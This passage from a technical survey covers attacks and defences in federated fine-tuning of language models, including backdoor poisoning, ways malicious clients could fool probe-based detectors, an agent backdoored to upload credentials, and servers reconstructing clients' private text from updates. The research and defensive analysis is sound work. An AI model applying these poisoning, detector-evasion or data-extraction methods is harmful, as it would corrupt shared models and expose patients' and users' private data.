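| Shadow-level probe | 91.92 | 97.88 |

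On Llama, all three versions did far better than the robust rules. On Qwen, Multi-Krum beat the step-level and client-level probes in this comparison, but both probes did better than every other rule on the remaining three pairs of datasets. The shadow-level version worked well on both models and added little training time, but it doubled the memory needed for training.

The probe does not need an honest majority, because it classifies each client separately. With five malicious clients out of ten, Llama still scored 94.04 with the shadow-level version. If the probe classifies every client in a round as malicious, the server skips the round. The server relies on the labelled examples instead of an honest majority, so these examples belong in the threat model.

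Tao and colleagues built their probes with text from the same collections as their test data, though they used different samples. They report no test with harmful text from another source. A probe may also fail on a different base model, and it requires all clients to start from the same random adapter, which Tao and colleagues acknowledge may be hard to guarantee.

All the malicious clients in these tests trained as prescribed, and none tried to deceive the probe. A client that controls its own training software would have more options, which depend on the version:

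- **Step-level:** the server learns about intermediate steps only from the client. A malicious client could report nine ordinary-looking steps and a harmful final update. Even if the probe flagged that update, the client would keep a weight of about 0.9.
- **Client-level:** the server scores the same update that it adds to the model, so the client cannot show it one adapter and submit another. But the probe reads only the first layer's $B$ matrices, and the client could confine the harmful change to other parts of the adapter.
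- **Shadow-level:** the client could train the shadow adapter on harmless text and the real one on harmful text. The shadow would pass every check, and the client would keep its full weight.

The version with the best results is therefore probably the easiest to deceive, since nothing links the adapter the server inspects to the one it uses. However, deceiving it requires model poisoning.

The step-level and client-level versions are also vulnerable to clients that turn malicious late. The probe becomes less precise as the shared model changes, so the server fixes every client's weight after 20 rounds. A client that trains on harmless data for those rounds keeps its good rating for the other 80, whatever it then sends. Even an attacker limited to data poisoning could exploit this if it can change the training data partway through.

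### Checking two matrices separately

The probe relies on $B$ alone, but the model's behaviour depends on the product $BA$. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security*, study a wider form of this problem, in federations where the server checks and averages the $A$ and $B$ matrices separately and never examines their product.

For example, suppose $A$ and $B$ are numbers instead of matrices, and the server accepts any value between 1 and 3 for each. A client that sends $A = 3$ and $B = 1$ passes with a product of 3, and a client that sends 3 for both passes with a product of 9. The second product is three times as large, even though both of its factors are in the normal range.

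Averaging the factors separately also distorts the correction, as in the earlier LoRA example, and this can happen even when every client's product is the same. Let one honest client send $A = 3$ and $B = 1$, and another $A = 1$ and $B = 3$. Both products are 3, but the averaged factors are 2 and 2, so the shared model receives a correction of 4, which neither client asked for. In general, for $n$ clients with equal weights and averages $\bar A$ and $\bar B$,

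$$\bar B \bar A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i B_i A_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (B_i - \bar B)(A_i - \bar A).$$

The last term depends on how the clients' matrices vary together. In the example it is −1, and subtracting it from 3 gives 4. Both clients' products are 3, so the server would miss this effect if it checked only those. It also has to check the product of the averages.

Dong and colleagues tested an attack that exploits defenses that check each matrix separately. Two of the ten clients were malicious but did not cooperate, and all ten took part in every round. The paper describes the malicious clients as following the protocol, but they write their own updates, which is model poisoning. A limit on the size of each matrix caught none of the malicious updates. FoolsGold, which looks for clients with suspiciously similar updates, caught 1.2%, and a third detector caught none while flagging 13.65%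 of the honest updates. Dong and colleagues did not test Krum or the trimmed mean.

The damage was moderate. The share of answers with openly malicious content rose from 1.4 to 6.6% for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and from 3.1 to 5.1% for a 33-billion-parameter one. Dong and colleagues also report an increase of 833%, but this was on a single topic, where the share rose from 0.81 to 7.56%. Their results for BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, are inconsistent for the 13-billion-parameter Llama model. In the text, the score falls from 0.83 to 0.71, but in the table it rises from 0.77 to 0.83.

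They suggest that servers check the product as well, but warn that this would cost some of LoRA's efficiency. For simple checks the cost can be small, because the server can find the length of the product without computing the product itself:

$$\lVert BA \rVert^2 = \operatorname{tr}\big((B^\top B)(A A^\top)\big),$$

where tr adds up the diagonal entries. For a rank-4 adapter on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this takes about 131,000 multiplications, compared with 67 million for the full product. Similar formulas give the distance between two clients' products, so a server could run Krum on them too. Dong and colleagues call the weakness structural, but it follows from the choice to inspect and average the factors separately. They did not test whether inspecting the product would stop their attack.

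### Judging an adapter by its behaviour

A server that inspects the product of the LoRA matrices can still miss a backdoor. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, applied AlignIns, a detector that compares the signs and directions of updates, to these products. It missed up to a quarter of the malicious adapters and rejected more than a third of the honest ones.

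In a federation without a server, each of 16 clients sent its adapter directly to three neighbours and averaged its own adapter with the three it received. Only one client (6% of the federation) was malicious, but its adapter made up a quarter of the average at each of its neighbours. The malicious client planted the word "BadMagic" in training instructions and paired those instructions with refusals. Without a defence, its neighbours' models refused 48 to 63% of prompts that contained the word, depending on the model and dataset. In one setting, the backdoor had almost no effect for the first ten to twelve of 24 rounds and then spread quickly, so a short trial would have missed it.

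In Chorus, a defence by Biswas and colleagues, each client tests the adapters it receives by prompting them. In one test, the prompt includes an example instruction that contains an arbitrary trigger word and is answered with a refusal. A backdoored model is more likely than a clean one to copy this refusal, even if the word is not the attacker's trigger. The neighbouring clients that received the adapter share their results and reject it if most of them find that it refuses more than 25% of the prompts.

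The other test looks for a memorised refusal. The client collects sentences that the adapter tends to produce and measures how much more likely each one becomes when the prompt already contains it as an example. For a model $\theta$ and a sentence $y$, this is

$$\Delta(\theta, y) = \text{average of } \big[\ell_\theta(y \mid \text{shown}) - \ell_\theta(y \mid \text{not shown})\big],$$

where $\ell_\theta$ is the logarithm of the probability per token (a word or part of a word). Seeing the sentence makes little difference to a model that has memorised it. In one case, $\Delta$ was 1.07 for the receiving client's own model and −0.08 for the attacker's. The client divides the second number by the first and rejects the adapter if the result is below 0.1. In runs with one to three attackers, this ratio never exceeded 0.024 for malicious adapters and never fell below 0.110 for honest ones. The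 threshold separates the two groups perfectly, but it lies close to the lowest honest value and could reject honest adapters in other settings.

In the main experiments with one attacker, Chorus detected every malicious adapter, rejected at most 4.7% of the honest ones and reduced the average refusal rate at the attacker's neighbours to 2.2% or less. Training took three to four times as long.

Chorus assumes an honest majority in every neighbourhood, which is stricter than an honest majority overall. With three neighbours each, no client may have more than one malicious neighbour. Two attackers among 16 clients can violate this assumption if they share a neighbour. Three clients receive that neighbour's adapter, so the two attackers can outvote the third and have an honest adapter rejected. If the clients form a ring in which each is also connected to the one opposite, two randomly placed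 attackers share a neighbour with probability 4/15, or 27%.

The experiments also cover only backdoors that cause refusals. In the example of the ten hospitals, the attacker wants the model to recommend a certain drug, which involves no refusal. The test that counts refusals would probably miss this backdoor, and a drug's name may be too short for the test that looks for memorised sentences.

### Clients that extract other clients' text

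A client may also want the other clients' data. *FLTrojan* (Rashid, Dasu and colleagues, 2023) shows that it can recover some of this data without the server's help. The attacker sees the shared model in every round and knows the words that usually come before a secret, such as those that introduce a credit card number. It does not know whose secrets it will find, and it cannot single out a victim unless the server cooperates.

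The attack works because a shared model gradually forgets one client's text as it trains on the text of others, so a version from the middle of training can reveal more than the final model. The attacker keeps these versions, identifies the rounds in which clients with sensitive text took part, and adjusts its copies of the model to bring out what they have memorised. Rashid and colleagues recovered up to 63% of the sensitive text in this way without interfering with the training, and up to 71% when the attacker also tampered with the shared model through its updates. Both figures are the best results across several models, and some of the sensitive text was artificial text that the researchers had planted.

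A client that attacks without interfering with training is honest-but-curious, a label usually reserved for the server. No aggregation rule can detect such a client, because its updates are the same as an honest client's, and one is enough for the attack. The threat model for the ten hospitals lists only the server as a possible attacker on patients' notes. It should also list the other hospitals, because every hospital receives the shared adapters in all 100 rounds and knows how doctors phrase their notes.

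Differential privacy would limit this leakage, but it damages the model more in a small federation. Chen and colleagues added noise for ε = 3 to their ten-client federation, which stopped every backdoor in the test with insults but made the model produce nonsense. Google can use differential privacy for its keyboard models partly because thousands of phones take part in each round. Noise of a given size, added to the sum of the updates, changes the average 650 times less with 6,500 phones than with ten hospitals.

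## Poisoned text in the data of honest clients

A client can follow the training protocol exactly and still help plant a backdoor if someone has put poisoned text in its data. Threat models usually obscure this possibility by using "honest" to mean both that a client follows the protocol and that its data are clean. Krum's proof needs both assumptions, since a client that follows the protocol on poisoned text estimates the wrong gradient. A malicious client that deliberately poisoned the same data would send the same update, so the server cannot tell the two apart.

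For a phone keyboard, the two assumptions mostly hold together, because the data are what the phone's owner typed. But organisations that fine-tune language models often add text from the web, crowd workers or logs of users' conversations. The ten hospitals might supplement their notes with a public collection of sample discharge letters. If an outsider has planted examples in that collection, all ten hospitals train on them, even though nobody has broken into any hospital. Contracts and professional security do little to prevent this.

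### Ten clients that all follow the protocol

Zhao and colleagues tested such an attack on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, in the ten-client setup that the hospital example is based on. They call a client that holds some of the planted text an "affected client".

The researchers used two kinds of trigger, the ordinary word "Firstly" and odd strings such as "cf" and "tq". In a conversation with ChatGPT, they showed how an adversary could create examples with an ordinary word as the trigger. They told the chatbot to add an invitation to click a malicious link whenever a question contained such a word. If a company later trains on its users' conversations, the exchange becomes a poisoned example.

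With 10% of the training data poisoned, the backdoor worked on 92.8 to 99.5% of questions containing the trigger, depending on the model, dataset and trigger. The ordinary-word trigger worked about as well as the odd strings, and accuracy on other questions fell only slightly. The next table compares different ways of placing the poison.

| Placement | Poisoned share of all data | Attack success rate |
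|---|---|---|
| 10% of one client's data | 1% | under 1% |
| 2% of every client's data | 2% | over 70% |
| 10% of four clients' data | 4% | over 60% |
| 6% of every client's data | 6% | about 95% |

The figures are approximate, but they suggest that an adversary does better by spreading poisoned text across many clients. Poisoning two per cent of every client's data worked about as well as concentrating twice as much poisoned text in four clients. This may be because a client with many poisoned examples soon learns the backdoor in local training, after which further examples add little to its update.

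These findings apply to clients with similar data, which Zhao and colleagues used in their main experiments. The federation was also small, and every poisoned example could influence the model in each of the 100 rounds.

### Why small pushes survive averaging

Suppose the poisoned text makes each client raise a parameter by 0.1 per round, while ordinary differences between clients' updates have a standard deviation of 0.3. The increase is hard to see in any single update. Averaging ten updates leaves it at 0.1 but reduces the random variation to 0.3/√10, or about 0.095. After 100 rounds the increase adds up to 10, while the variation grows only to about 0.95. If only four of the ten clients are affected, the total increase is 4, which is still about four times the variation.

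Zhao and colleagues measure this effect with a backdoor signal-to-noise ratio. They first estimate the direction in which the poison pushes the model by subtracting the clean clients' average update from the affected clients' average:

$$\hat v = \frac{\bar\Delta_{\text{affected}} - \bar\Delta_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert \bar\Delta_{\text{affected}} - \bar\Delta_{\text{clean}} \rVert} .$$

They then split the combined update $\Delta$ into the part that lies along this direction, $P\Delta$, and the rest. The ratio compares their squared lengths:

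$$\text{BSNR} = \frac{\lVert P\Delta \rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta - P\Delta \rVert^2} .$$

For example, suppose the clean clients' average update is (1, 0) and the affected clients' is (1, 0.3). If four of ten clients are affected, the combined update is (1, 0.12) and the ratio is 0.0144. The "noise" in the denominator is mostly useful training on the main task.

In the experiments, the ratio rose quickly, peaked and then declined slowly. Once the model has learned the backdoor, the poisoned examples no longer produce large errors, so the affected clients' updates begin to resemble clean ones. A server that starts comparing updates late in training may therefore detect nothing unusual, even though the model already contains the backdoor.

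The ratio helps to explain the attack, but a server cannot use it to detect one, because computing it requires knowing which clients are affected. It is also undefined when every client's data contain poison, since it needs at least one clean client. A lower ratio does not always mean less danger. The ratio was highest when half of the clients were affected, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the fall beyond that point to the shrinking clean group, which gives a poor estimate of the direction, rather than to a weaker backdoor.

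### When most clients are affected

In the paper's experiments, Krum and FreqFed, which clusters updates by their frequency components, both kept the attack success rate close to zero while fewer than half of the clients were affected. Krum did so even with four affected clients among ten, one more than its original proof allows. Both defences failed once affected clients were in the majority. These results support a narrower conclusion than the abstract's claim that existing defences are "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat.

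The majority assumption predicts this failure. A robust rule treats the largest group of similar updates as normal and doesn't distinguish malicious clients from honest ones with bad data. The number of clients a server must tolerate, $f$, should therefore include honest clients with poisoned data. The one exception to the pattern was FoundationFL, which adds synthetic updates before applying a rule such as the median. The attack success rate against it rose even when most clients were clean.

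The threat is still serious because an adversary can get poisoned text into the data of a majority of clients much more easily than it can make a majority of them malicious. Poisoning a single popular dataset may be enough.

Theory gives some support for treating bad data as a form of misbehaviour. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (2024) proves that methods designed for arbitrary misbehaviour are also optimal, in a precise sense, when the adversary can only corrupt data. The proof covers clients whose data can be fully corrupted and clients whose data can be only partly corrupted. When data differ between clients, the fully corruptible clients do more harm.

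If the adversary can change only the labels, however, a robust rule may be the worse choice. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) proves that plain averaging has a better error bound than leading robust rules in this case, provided that clients' data differ enough. Both results concern overall learning quality, so neither shows which rule better stops a backdoor.

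### Counting poisoned documents

Zhao and colleagues state the amount of poison as a percentage, as most papers do. In ordinary training on one central dataset, the percentage is a poor guide to whether an attack will work. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

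A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked for every model size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three cases, the backdoor passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is 5 to 9% of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1% of the largest. They fitted the formula

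$$\text{success rate} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{m}}$$

for $m$ poisoned examples among $n$ in total. By this formula, a hundred times as much data raises the number needed for 80% success only from about 32 to 37. Both numbers are lower than the experiments found, so the formula shows how weakly the requirement depends on $n$ but not how many examples an attacker needs.

The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the behaviour being taught and the training settings. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) found a threshold of about 50 for a backdoor that makes Llama models agree to harmful requests, in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter agent to upload its user's credentials whenever the system date was in 2026. In 161 training runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned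 examples, even when 750 made up 49% of the data. In Souly and colleagues' tests, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

Later training on clean data can remove a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the backdoor's success to nearly zero. But Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that backdoors from poisoned pre-training text can survive clean fine-tuning.

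*The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) builds a defence on this effect for a system in which a model's owner delegates each training step to one outside trainer. The owner verifies about 10% of the steps and relies on honest trainers to remove the backdoors that malicious trainers plant. The argument treats every honest trainer's step as clean. If an honest trainer's batch contains poisoned text, the step may strengthen the backdoor instead, and checking that the trainer computed the step correctly would not reveal this.

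### Do percentages still make sense in a federation?

If the number of poisoned examples, rather than their share of the data, also decided the outcome in federated learning, limits stated as percentages would protect less as federations grew. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider data poisoning realistic for up to 0.1% of phones. In a federation of a million phones, that is 1,000 phones. One poisoned example on each would roughly match the number at which *SilentCall*'s backdoor became common, about 1,000, and exceed every other threshold above. Across ten hospitals with 10,000 notes each, 250 poisoned notes are only 0.25% of the data.

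But averaging changes the calculation. In centralised training with a single pass over the data, a poisoned example contributes to one training step, as one member of a batch of $b$ examples. If $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ the push that one poisoned example gives towards the backdoor, $m$ examples push the model by roughly

$$\frac{\eta\, m\, g}{b}$$

in total. More clean data means more steps, but it does not reduce this amount. In a federation, the server also divides each client's push by the number of clients, $K$, and the clients repeat their training in each of $T$ rounds. With equal weights and one pass per round, the total becomes

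$$\frac{\eta\, m\, g}{b} \cdot \frac{T}{K} .$$

Over 100 rounds, the push is ten times as large as in centralised training with ten clients, and a tenth as large with 1,000. Extra clean text at existing clients would then offer little protection, while extra clean clients would dilute the poison unless training also ran for more rounds. On this reasoning, the important quantity is the average number of poisoned examples per client. The estimate is rough because it ignores how the push fades once the model has learned the backdoor and how clean training erodes the backdoor.

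Existing experiments cannot confirm or refute this claim. Souly and colleagues trained every model centrally. Zhao and colleagues varied the poisoned share of a fixed-size dataset, so the number of poisoned examples rose with the share. A test that separates the effects of number and share would keep the number of poisoned examples fixed, first while adding clean text to the same clients and then while adding clean clients.

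Parallel training could matter too. Souly and colleagues found that an attack needs more poisoned examples when many of them fall into the same batch, and suggest that the model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data for the attack to work. Clients in a federation train in parallel, so ten of them may learn from poisoned text without giving the shared model ten successive steps on it.

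### Filtering the data before training

If poison reaches most clients, a defence has to look at individual examples, and in a federation only the clients can do that. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProtegoFed*, propose a filter that runs once, before the first round. The team includes all three authors of the signal-to-noise paper. The filter works as follows:

1. Each client computes the gradient that every one of its examples produces in the $B$ matrix of the last layer's adapter. It converts the gradients into frequency components, in which poisoned examples tend to stand out.
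2. The client clusters its examples and sends the server the average of the largest cluster.
3. The server clusters these averages in turn, and sends every client the average of the largest group as a reference for clean data.
4. Each client clusters its examples again, with the reference added. It trains only on the examples that fall into the same cluster as the reference.

The exchange with the server helps clients find poisoned text when they have too few examples, or too many poisoned ones, to recognise it on their own. In tests where some clients held mostly poisoned data, local clustering found about half of the poisoned examples, while the full procedure found nearly all of them.

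The main experiments used 25 clients, and 10% of each client's data was poisoned. Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and FreqFed each left the attack success rate above 70% in at least 12 of the 16 combinations of dataset and attack. ProtegoFed reduced it to zero in all 16 and found 92 to 100% of the poisoned examples. The filter took about 13 seconds, and with entirely clean data it lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

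ProtegoFed needs clean data to form the largest group among the averages that the server receives, but it does not need a majority of clean clients. In one test, two attackers used different triggers, and each attacker's poison dominated the data of 30% of the clients. The clean clients were the largest group at 40%, and the filter found 98.8% of the poisoned examples. If a single attacker had poisoned the full 60%, the server would probably have chosen the poisoned group as its reference.

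The threat model assumes that the server and every client cooperate. A malicious server could send a false reference that makes clients keep the poison and discard the clean text. A malicious client can skip the filter. When 40% of the clients did so and sent misleading averages, the honest clients still found 99.5% of their poisoned examples, but the backdoor worked on about 40% of triggered inputs. Adding FreqFed on the server reduced the backdoor's success rate to zero. The combination therefore needs most clients to be honest and the largest group to have clean data.

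It is less clear which backdoors the filter can recognise. In the main tests, every poisoned example taught the model to add the same sentence with a malicious link, so the examples had similar gradients. When the researchers paired one trigger with four different outputs, the filter found only 62% of the poisoned examples. They consider this a minor problem because the backdoor then worked less than 1% of the time, even without a defence. But Souly and colleagues' models learned to answer in German or to comply with harmful requests, both of which produce different text for each prompt. A backdoor that recommends a certain drug in discharge letters would also produce text that varies from letter to letter, and the *ProtegoFed* experiments do not include one.

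## Why the server is assumed to follow the protocol

Most of the defences described so far run on the server, which computes the median or scores the updates with a probe. The clients accept whatever model comes back. Papers on poisoning therefore usually assume an honest server, while papers on privacy often assume an honest-but-curious one. The ten hospitals assume their contractor is honest but curious.

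### Reasons for trusting the server

One reason to assume that the server follows the protocol is that its operator wants a good model. This is convincing for Google, whose own product uses the keyboard models, but less so for a contractor that earns the same fee whatever the model's quality. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (Zhu, Dai et al., 2026) considers a cloud company that hosts the server and colludes with an outside business, such as a clinic that wants the model to recommend it. The cloud company could want a good model and still cheat, because a backdoor can leave ordinary answers intact. An operator that wants the clients' data may need to break the protocol in only one round, and can then train the model properly.

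Clients might also notice if the server deviates. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) cite research in which tampering left anomalies that clients could detect in the model or its gradients. But someone has to look for these anomalies, and in *MineGrad*, Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) point out that users often download pre-trained models without any formal check and that devices tend to train in the background at night. The risk of detection may deter an operator from tampering with the model, but it does not deter the operator from reading the updates, because clients cannot detect an honest-but-curious server.

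A company that attacked its own customers would risk lawsuits and damage to its reputation. However, the attacker may not be the company. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists a rogue employee, a hacker and a competitor among those who might get hold of the updates. Regulators may also object even if the operator behaves well. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot project in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish privacy authority concluded that the weights each provider shared might contain sensitive information that an attack could expose, and the project ended without an extension. The authority has since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that someone assesses the risks of each project.

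Researchers who design attacks have a different reason to assume an honest-but-curious server. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov et al., 2026) makes this assumption because it restricts the attacker more. An attack that succeeds under this restriction is also available to a server that can deviate from the protocol, but a defence that holds under it may not stop such a server.

If a system relies on the server to add the noise for differential privacy, a server that leaves out the noise removes the protection. Valadi and colleagues also assume that the server follows the protocol. They conclude that a server is unlikely to recover images from modern image models, but they explicitly exclude servers that tamper with the model.

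### How gradients reveal text

A language model stores a table with a vector, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary, and looks up only the rows for tokens in the client's text. As in McMahan and colleagues' simple model, the non-zero rows of the table's gradient therefore show which tokens occurred, but not their order. The tokens are harder to identify if the model also uses this table to score its output, because every row then receives some gradient.

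LoRA freezes the embedding table, so clients do not send this gradient. But the gradients of other layers also contain information about the text. Let $Z$ be a matrix with one row for each of the client's $T$ tokens, containing that token's vector of $d$ numbers as it enters a layer. The layer multiplies $Z$ by a weight matrix $W$ to produce $Q = ZW$. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss, the gradient for $W$ is

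$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = Z^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial Q}.$$

Every column of this gradient is a weighted sum of the rows of $Z$. The columns span the same subspace as the token vectors if there are fewer tokens than dimensions ($T < d$) and the rows of $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial Q$ are linearly independent.

Suppose $d = 3$ and the text has two tokens, with vectors (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). In any weighted sum of these, the third number equals twice the first plus the second. The server can work out this rule from the gradient and test every token in the vocabulary against it. A token with the vector (1, 0, 0) breaks the rule, so it was not in the text. A wrong token may pass by chance in three dimensions, but this is very unlikely if a text of 500 tokens spans 500 of 4,096 dimensions. Once the number of tokens reaches $d$, their weighted sums can fill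 the whole space, in which case the test excludes nothing.

The server finds the order of the tokens from deeper layers, where a token's vector also depends on other tokens in the text. In a decoder, the kind of model that writes text, the vector depends only on the token itself and the tokens before it, so the server can reconstruct the text from left to right. In an encoder, every vector depends on every token, so the server has to reconstruct all the tokens together.

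DAGER, an earlier attack, accepts a token only if its distance from the subspace is below a fixed threshold. In the example, (1, 0, 0) is about 0.82 from the subspace and a correct token is at distance zero. If noise tilts the subspace so that a correct token lies 0.04 away, a strict threshold rejects it, even though it is much closer than the wrong one. Kalikman and colleagues' attack, TIGER, has no such threshold. It starts from random vectors and gradually adjusts them to reduce their distance from the subspaces of up to 15 layers. It then replaces each vector with the most similar token in the vocabulary.

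### What an observing server can recover

Kalikman and colleagues tested TIGER on passages from Wikipedia. The attacker saw one client's gradient for a single batch, except for the embedding layer, and knew the number and length of the texts in the batch. The table gives results for a decoder, Gemma 3 4B, and an encoder, EmbeddingGemma 300M. The last two columns are ROUGE-1, which scores the recovered tokens in any order, and ROUGE-L, which also takes their order into account. Both run from 0 to 100.

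| Model | Texts in batch | Tokens per text | Noise (σ) | Tokens | Tokens in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder | 1 | 16 | 0 | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| Decoder | 8 | 16 | 0 | 92.2 | 92.2 |
| Decoder | 1 | 128 | 0.00005 | 91.2 | 89.4 |
| Decoder | 8 | 16 | 0.00005 | 39.7 | 38.9 |
| Decoder | 1 | 16 | 0.001 | 71.1 | 67.8 |
| Decoder | 8 | 16 | 0.001 | 19.4 | 17.8 |
| Encoder | 1 | 16 | 0 | 90.8 | 86.7 |
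| Encoder | 1 | 256 | 0 | 64.5 | 26.5 |
| Encoder | 16 | 16 | 0 | 60.3 | 50.7 |

With noise, the number of texts matters more than their total length. One text of 128 tokens was much easier to recover than eight texts of 16 tokens. Without noise, DAGER scored between 86 and 94 on the decoder, but it scored zero at every noise level tested. It also scored zero when the client stored its gradients at lower precision, which reduced TIGER's score by only about five points.

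These results do not rule out noise as a defence. In a separate fine-tuning test, Kalikman and colleagues found that noise hardly affected the decoder's accuracy until σ exceeded 0.01, but they tested the attack only against noise up to σ = 0.001. Noise ten times as strong might stop the attack with little loss of accuracy.

Chen and colleagues studied bottleneck adapters, which are small networks inserted between a model's frozen layers, not the matrix pairs used by LoRA. Each neuron in the first layer of such an adapter has weights and a bias. If only one token, with vector $x$, activates a neuron, the gradient is $g x$ for the weights and $g$ for the bias, where $g$ is a number. The server divides the first by the second to get $x$. If several tokens activate the neuron, the server gets a mixture of their vectors, but the mixtures from all the neurons span a subspace that it can use to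 test tokens. The server then assembles the tokens into sentences, discards ungrammatical ones and checks the rest against the gradients of a deeper adapter.

The attack recovered the text almost perfectly from BERT, GPT-2 Large and Qwen2.5-7B on three datasets when batches contained up to eight sentences. On Qwen, it still scored 100 with 128 sentences per batch. On GPT-2 Large, it scored 100 with batches of 128 on a dataset of linguistic example sentences, but recovered nothing from batches of 64 or more on two datasets of film reviews.

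Chen and colleagues prove that the attack cannot recover more distinct tokens than the adapter has neurons in its narrow layer. This limit explains the failure on GPT-2 better than their suggestion that the model's left-to-right processing may be responsible, because Qwen also processes text left to right. In the main experiments, the narrow layer was half as wide as the model, which gives 640 neurons for GPT-2 Large and 1,792 for Qwen. Narrower adapters leaked less text.

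Chen and colleagues also tested noise as a defence, and report that enough noise to stop the attack made the model unusable. But the server added the noise after aggregating the updates. That would not protect the clients from the server itself, which has already received their updates without noise.

### How much of this applies to the ten hospitals?

The hospitals use rank-4 LoRA adapters, which reveal much less than a full gradient. Zhu and colleagues prove that the gradient of a rank-$r$ adapter reveals at most $r$ dimensions to the server in each training step. Sami and colleagues note that the DAGER attack therefore works only if a batch has no more tokens than the adapter's rank, which is four here. Each hospital also trains on all its notes before sending an update. If it has 10,000 notes of 500 tokens each, the update combines many training steps on a total of 5 million tokens, far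 more than the 4,096 dimensions of a typical layer.

These limits apply to particular attacks, so they don't prove that the notes are safe. A server may also learn something useful without recovering whole sentences. Zhu and colleagues recovered only a set of likely tokens from each update, then had another language model use them to write plausible examples. Their clients trained on 20 examples at a time, about 3,800 tokens in total.

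The operator may also be able to choose settings that leak more. Zhu and colleagues let the server set the training configuration, which an honest-but-curious server could do without breaking the protocol. If the contractor tells each hospital to send an update after every small batch, or to use a much higher rank, the updates will reveal more. The threat model should therefore state who chooses these settings.

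### Evidence from image models

Valadi and colleagues reach a more reassuring conclusion, but they tested no language models. They tested image classifiers, including ResNet, ConvNeXt and several vision transformers, and three object detectors. In the attack they studied, the server guesses an image, computes the gradient it would produce and adjusts the guess until that gradient matches the client's. They consider recovery improbable for modern models in realistic configurations, even when the client trains on one image at a time. All three object detectors resisted the attack under normal training. Only the smallest, YOLOv8-nano, became vulnerable when clients switched the model to the mode normally used for making predictions.

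Valadi and colleagues gave their attacker the correct labels, which made its task easier, but no generative model trained on similar images. They acknowledge that such a model could make attacks considerably stronger, and that their findings may not apply to other kinds of data.

Language models probably behave differently from image models. A text consists of tokens from a known vocabulary, so the server can test each one, while an image could contain almost any combination of pixel values. TIGER and the attack on adapters also use the subspace spanned by the inputs instead of trying to match the whole gradient. The study's finding that one family of attacks often fails on images is compatible with the successful attacks on text.

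### A server that tampers with the model

A malicious server can change the model so that the clients' updates reveal more. In Sami and colleagues' attack, the server supplies the initial LoRA adapters and a pre-trained model that it has altered. The altered model passes the token vectors through its layers almost unchanged and makes each column of an adapter's gradient mostly reflect the token at one position in the text. A rank-4 adapter then reveals four tokens, and adapters in other layers reveal the tokens at other positions. This avoids DAGER's limit on the number of tokens.

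In tests on text classification with RoBERTa, four layers of rank-4 adapters were enough for the server to recover 16-token texts almost perfectly. When the client trained on eight texts at once, the server recovered 98 to almost 100% of the tokens, depending on the dataset. With 64 texts at once, it still recovered 42 to 52%.

The altered model is not meant to be useful. Sami and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, because the server needs only one round and can attack early in training, when clients expect poor accuracy. That is plausible for phones, but a hospital could easily protect itself by comparing the model with the copy on the publisher's website, or by having it draft a few letters before training it on real notes. Sami and colleagues leave a version that preserves accuracy to future work.

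*TriShield* (Wei, 2026) describes another attack, NeuroImprint, in which the server plants special neurons in the adapter and leaves the pre-trained model unchanged. Each of these neurons is meant to store one training example, which the server recovers by dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient. According to Wei, the attack recovers 59 to 79% of the training data without making the model less useful. Neither checking the pre-trained model nor testing the quality of the model's answers would reveal the attack.

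### A server that plants advertisements

The server can also attack the model that the clients receive. In Zhu and colleagues' attack, the server waits until training has finished, then trains the combined model a little further on examples that contain a backdoor. When a user asks a medical question and also asks for a clinic, the model answers and recommends a particular clinic. Zhu and colleagues call this server "malicious yet protocol-compliant", but a server that retrains the combined model before releasing it no longer follows the protocol.

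The server's difficulty is planting the backdoor without making other answers worse. The next table compares sources of training examples for this last step, using Llama 3.1 8B and one medical dataset. Another language model rated the answers to ordinary questions from 0 to 10.

| Source of the examples | Success with trigger | Quality of ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | – | 7.69 |
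| Written by a language model that knew only the topic | 93% | 4.67 |
| A different public medical dataset | 32% | 5.75 |
| The clients' own data | 95% | 7.47 |
| Reconstructed from the clients' updates | 95% | 7.41 |

The server could have planted a backdoor without any information from the clients, but users would probably have noticed that the model's answers were worse. The clients' updates gave the server enough information to imitate their data and hide the change. Preventing leaks from the updates would therefore make this attack easier to notice, but the server could still carry it out.

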